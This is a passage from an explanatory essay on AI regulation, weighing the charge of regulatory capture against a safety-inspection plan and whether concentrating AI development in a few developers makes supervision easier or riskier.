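According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic does have something to gain, since it can afford inspectors and a new rival might not be able to.

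Whether the charge is fair depends on the details of the law. Rules that apply only above a very high level of computing power would spare small firms, and the companies above that level are already rich. But such rules could still make it slower and more expensive for a challenger to catch up. A required wait would hold back the leaders most and give others time to catch up. It would also matter who chose the evaluators, because if developers could pick and pay their own, the tests would improve the companies' reputations more than they would increase public control.

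### Are fewer developers easier to supervise?

Some concentration may make AI safer. A regulator can station inspectors in five laboratories but not in five hundred, and five companies can more easily agree on precautions and check that the others follow them.

Whether having fewer developers is safer depends on the type of failure. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance each year of releasing a model with a dangerous fault, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such release in a year is about 5% with five developers and about 39% with fifty. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone start a pandemic, having fewer developers would be much safer.

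For faults that harm only a model's own users, the number of developers doesn't change the average share of users affected each year. If developers divide the users equally and each has a 1% chance of a fault in a given year, that average is 1%. With five developers, each fault affects 20% of users, while with fifty, faults are ten times as common but each affects only 2%. The smaller, more frequent failures leave most people with a working model and give everyone a chance to learn from the mistakes.

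If there were fewer developers, each would also have more power over the people supervising it. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that firms with market power have the means and a motive to gain political power, which they can use to protect their position. A government that relied on two or three AI suppliers might hesitate to shut one down, much as governments hesitated to let large banks fail in 2008.

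Inspectors also need enough skill to judge what they find, so supervising a few developers is easier only if universities, public laboratories or independent testers keep training skilled inspectors.
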